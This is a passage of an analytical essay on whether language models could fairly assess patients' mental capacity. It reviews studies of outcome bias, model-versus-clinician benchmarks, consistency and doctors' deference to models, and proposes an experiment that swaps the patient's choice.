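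Two forensic specialists scored these explanations out of six for how well they applied the law, considered less restrictive measures and admitted uncertainty. The average was 4.8, and 84% reached the level the researchers had set as adequate. But the same models disagreed with the doctors at least 70% of the time about guardianship at the person's own request. A reader cannot tell from a good explanation whether the verdict is good or whether the stated reasons led to it.

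The Polish study gives limited evidence that explanations and verdicts can diverge. Neither the models' nor the experts' ratings of how well a person functioned predicted whether they recommended care. When asked for definitions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication among the basic needs of life, but it did not recommend care more often as a result. The models also scored far higher than the experts on a questionnaire about willingness to admit error (41 against 29, out of a possible 45), but the scores had no connection with how consistent their decisions were. With seven models and 35 people, the study could have missed a small link. The result is still a reason not to treat a model's modest tone as evidence that it has been careful.

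A hospital could ask for a capacity report that it can check. The report would have to name the fact that the patient supposedly cannot weigh, quote what she said about it, and state what she would have had to say to pass. It would then show whether only agreement could have satisfied the assessor. Justice Major's question required the same of the doctors in *Starson*, and it is easier to insist on this from software than from a busy consultant.

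### Outcome bias and its relatives

No large survey of bias in language models quite covers outcome bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight other biases, using more than 2.8 million answers, and found average susceptibility ranging from 17.8% to 57.3%. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes the related hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable once it has happened. The test is to have a model estimate how well independent evaluators would guess a value, with and without telling the model the true value, and check whether the estimate changes. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research by Matsuura and colleagues that found changes of this kind when models compared clinical timelines.

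*Lessons from Luck* (2026) comes closest to testing outcome bias. The researchers built 256 simulated tasks, each with two tools whose reliability was on record. In a scripted first attempt, an agent used either the better or the worse tool, and the researchers assigned success or failure as if by chance. The model then wrote a lesson, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool. When the instruction for writing lessons included three sentences about judging the quality of a decision, the share of sessions that abandoned the better tool after an unlucky failure fell to 7.5%. So bad luck can mislead a model and a short reminder helps, at least when the odds are written down, but a ward has no record of the odds that a particular woman will fall at home.

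An AI assessor that gives its opinion before the outcome is known cannot be biased by that outcome, but it could still acquire outcome bias from its training data. If a developer trained a system on old discharge decisions and labelled those that ended in a fall as mistakes, the system would learn to doubt the capacity of people who want to go home. The records would not show which people staff had sent into care needlessly, so those decisions would not be labelled as mistakes.

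*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a data set for building AI simulations of more than 2,000 real people, includes a question that could test whether an AI assessor would judge the outcome. It is a version of Baron and Hershey's question about a doctor who goes ahead with a heart operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 when the patient lived and 0.88 when he died. Researchers could quickly put the question to any model, but this famous question and its correct response probably appear many times in the model's training data. A new story about a hospital discharge would be a better test.

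### Where an AI assessor could do better

MacIntyre and colleagues point out that an AI tool can be "good enough" at a messy task like assessing capacity sooner than at reading chest X-rays, because even the best-trained people find it so hard. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, measured how hard a related task is. A trained actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia, and 108 clinicians, mostly early in their careers, each watched at least one recording and marked each of 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. Ten language models did the same from written transcripts, and a panel of three experts supplied the reference standard.

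The clinicians were right 68% of the time on average, with individual scores from 36% to 89%. The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached 72%, although they could neither see nor hear the patient. The worst models did much worse than the clinicians. GPT-5.1's lead was not statistically reliable for any of the three patients individually, and three acted interviews provide limited evidence about real ones.

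Clinicians tended to report symptoms that the experts thought nobody could assess from the interview, whereas GPT-5.1 often called an item impossible to assess when the experts had marked it absent. In a capacity assessment, saying that an item cannot be assessed is safer than reporting a symptom without enough evidence. The presumption of capacity would then decide the matter, provided that the hospital did not read "cannot assess" as "incapable". But the model missed things that a person in the room would see, and it answered "cannot assess" 63% of the time on the nine items that depend on watching the patient.

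Lenz and colleagues also paired clinicians at random and found that the two disagreed on 35.5% of items. Settling these disagreements with GPT-5.1 was more accurate than picking one of the two clinicians at random. A board-certified psychiatrist did a little worse than the model for depression and mania and better for schizophrenia. This was a simulation after the fact, in which nobody argued with the model or deferred to it. Symptoms are also easier to judge than capacity in one respect, because a patient's refusal of treatment is not one of the items rated.

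AI systems are consistent, too. When Aydogan and colleagues repeated all 234 cases about a month later, Gemini gave the same answer 97% of the time and the other two models 94%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, models and 123 retired judges sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases, and the models' sentences varied significantly less. Two patients who gave the same answers would be more likely to get the same verdict from a model than from whichever doctors were on duty.

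Consistency protects patients from bad luck in who assesses them, but not from an error that every assessor makes. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports that models were more consistent than human jurors but shared some of their biases, such as treating defendants differently by race. The models were also influenced by how quickly someone had reported the crime, which hardly affected the human jurors. A patient whom one biased doctor finds incapable can ask for another doctor, but if every hospital in a region used the same biased system, a second assessment would have the same bias.

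Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, give the best reason to think that a model might ignore what it ought to ignore. They repeated on GPT-4o an experiment that others had run on 31 American federal judges, who decided an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's portrayal did not. If capacity worked the same way, a model might apply the statute without considering whether it would have made the patient's choice. But "use or weigh" has to be interpreted, unlike precedent, which can be looked up, and doctors' own views can influence the interpretation.

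A swap test is also much easier to run on an AI system than on a doctor, who would remember the first version. Each session with a model can start with no memory of the last one, so the same system can judge both versions a hundred times each. A hospital could run the test on a real patient's transcript before relying on the report, though someone would have to edit the transcript so that either choice could follow.

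Asking a model to reason before it judges may also help. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models that reasoned first were less affected by every bias tested, including a preference for longer answers. Together with the finding about phrases that sound like reasoning, this suggests asking for the analysis first and the verdict last, then checking the analysis against the transcript.

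### Screening patients and keeping a doctor in charge

MacIntyre and colleagues do not expect AI to replace doctors in this work soon. They suggest using it to sort patients into high, medium and low risk of lacking capacity, so that doctors know whom to interview. They also suggest using it as a check on the biases of the doctors who request assessments. This could help hospitals identify patients whose lack of capacity they now miss because the patients agree to treatment.

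Suppose a screening tool were used on the same 1,000 inpatients and flagged 90% of those who lack capacity and 10% of those who have it, regardless of what they chose. It would flag 308 people for an interview. If the interview were as accurate as before, it would correctly identify 211 patients who lacked capacity and wrongly judge that 7 others lacked it. When doctors interviewed only the patients who refused, they correctly identified 47 and wrongly judged 4. The extra 219 interviews would therefore find 164 more patients who need someone to decide with or for them. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's, which would not be true if both were biased against the same patients. A tool that treated refusal as a warning sign would lose most of this benefit.

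Their proposal to let AI apply the sliding scale is less attractive. They think AI would adjust the threshold to the danger more accurately than a person does, but the threshold rests on a judgment about harm, so there is no accurate value to find. A system that adjusted the threshold without disclosing it would be applying somebody's view of how bad the patient's choice was, while the result was presented as a measurement.

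A better idea of theirs is to have the software look for reasons why a patient has not understood, such as an explanation that was too difficult or a cultural misunderstanding, and produce material that suits her. The Act requires this kind of support before anyone finds incapacity, and a mistake would do little harm. They also imagine an algorithm that would read a patient's messages and posts after a finding of incapacity to predict what she would have wanted, though they consider this very unlikely in the near future.

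Their cautions are mostly about responsibility. If a system has proved more accurate than doctors on average, a doctor who overrides it takes a risk, but if the doctor defers to it, it is unclear who is responsible for the verdict. They also regard a capacity assessment as an intervention with side effects, and think the patient may benefit from being listened to. Some patients may refuse to let a machine take part, and it would be perverse to count that against them.

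Keeping a doctor in charge only helps if the doctor is willing to disagree with the model. In a part of the Turkish study with two forensic specialists and 60 cases, the specialists revised their recommendation in 13.3% of cases when working alone and in 6.7% when they had a model's opinion. Aydogan and colleagues cautiously read this as a sign of greater consistency. It could equally mean that a fluent opinion stopped the specialists from thinking again, a danger they also raise. The specialists always worked alone first, so practice may also explain the drop. One precaution is to have the doctor write down a conclusion before seeing the model's, and to treat a disagreement as a reason to talk to the patient again.

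### The experiment that would answer the question

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only a patient's choice and asks an AI system to judge capacity, though the methods needed for one already exist. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, sixty-two supervisors of trainee family doctors scored the trainees' diagnostic decisions in six written cases. The versions of each case differed only in the last sentence, which said whether things had gone well. The average score out of ten was 6.26 after a good result and 5.25 after a bad one.

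For capacity, researchers could start with 60 interview transcripts about treatments on which doctors might reasonably disagree. In 20 of them the patient's reasoning would be clearly good, in 20 clearly poor and in 20 somewhere between. A panel would grade the reasoning without seeing the choice, so that the reference standard could not contain a verdict on it. Each transcript would then have four endings:

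| Patient's choice | Doctor recommended the treatment | Doctor advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Agrees with the doctor | Disagrees with the doctor |
| Refuses | Disagrees with the doctor | Agrees with the doctor |

If refusing the treatment is the more dangerous choice, an assessor who responds to danger will doubt the capacity of both patients who refuse. An assessor who responds to disagreement will doubt the capacity of one patient who refuses and one who accepts. An assessor who judges only the reasoning will treat all four patients alike.

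Half the prompts could also say that the system is assisting a hospital and half that it is assisting the patient's lawyer, and half could reveal the choice at the top of the file and half at the end. That makes 960 versions, and running each ten times would take 9,600 answers per model, far fewer than the 2.8 million that Knipper and colleagues collected. Clinicians should judge the same transcripts for comparison, with each clinician seeing only one ending of each. A model that changed its verdict for 5% of refusing patients would fall short of the legal standard but might still do much better than clinicians.

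The results would hold only for the model version and wording tested. Aydogan and colleagues did not check whether small changes in wording altered the recommendations, and they note that companies update their models without saying so. A hospital that relied on such a system would need to repeat the experiment after every update.
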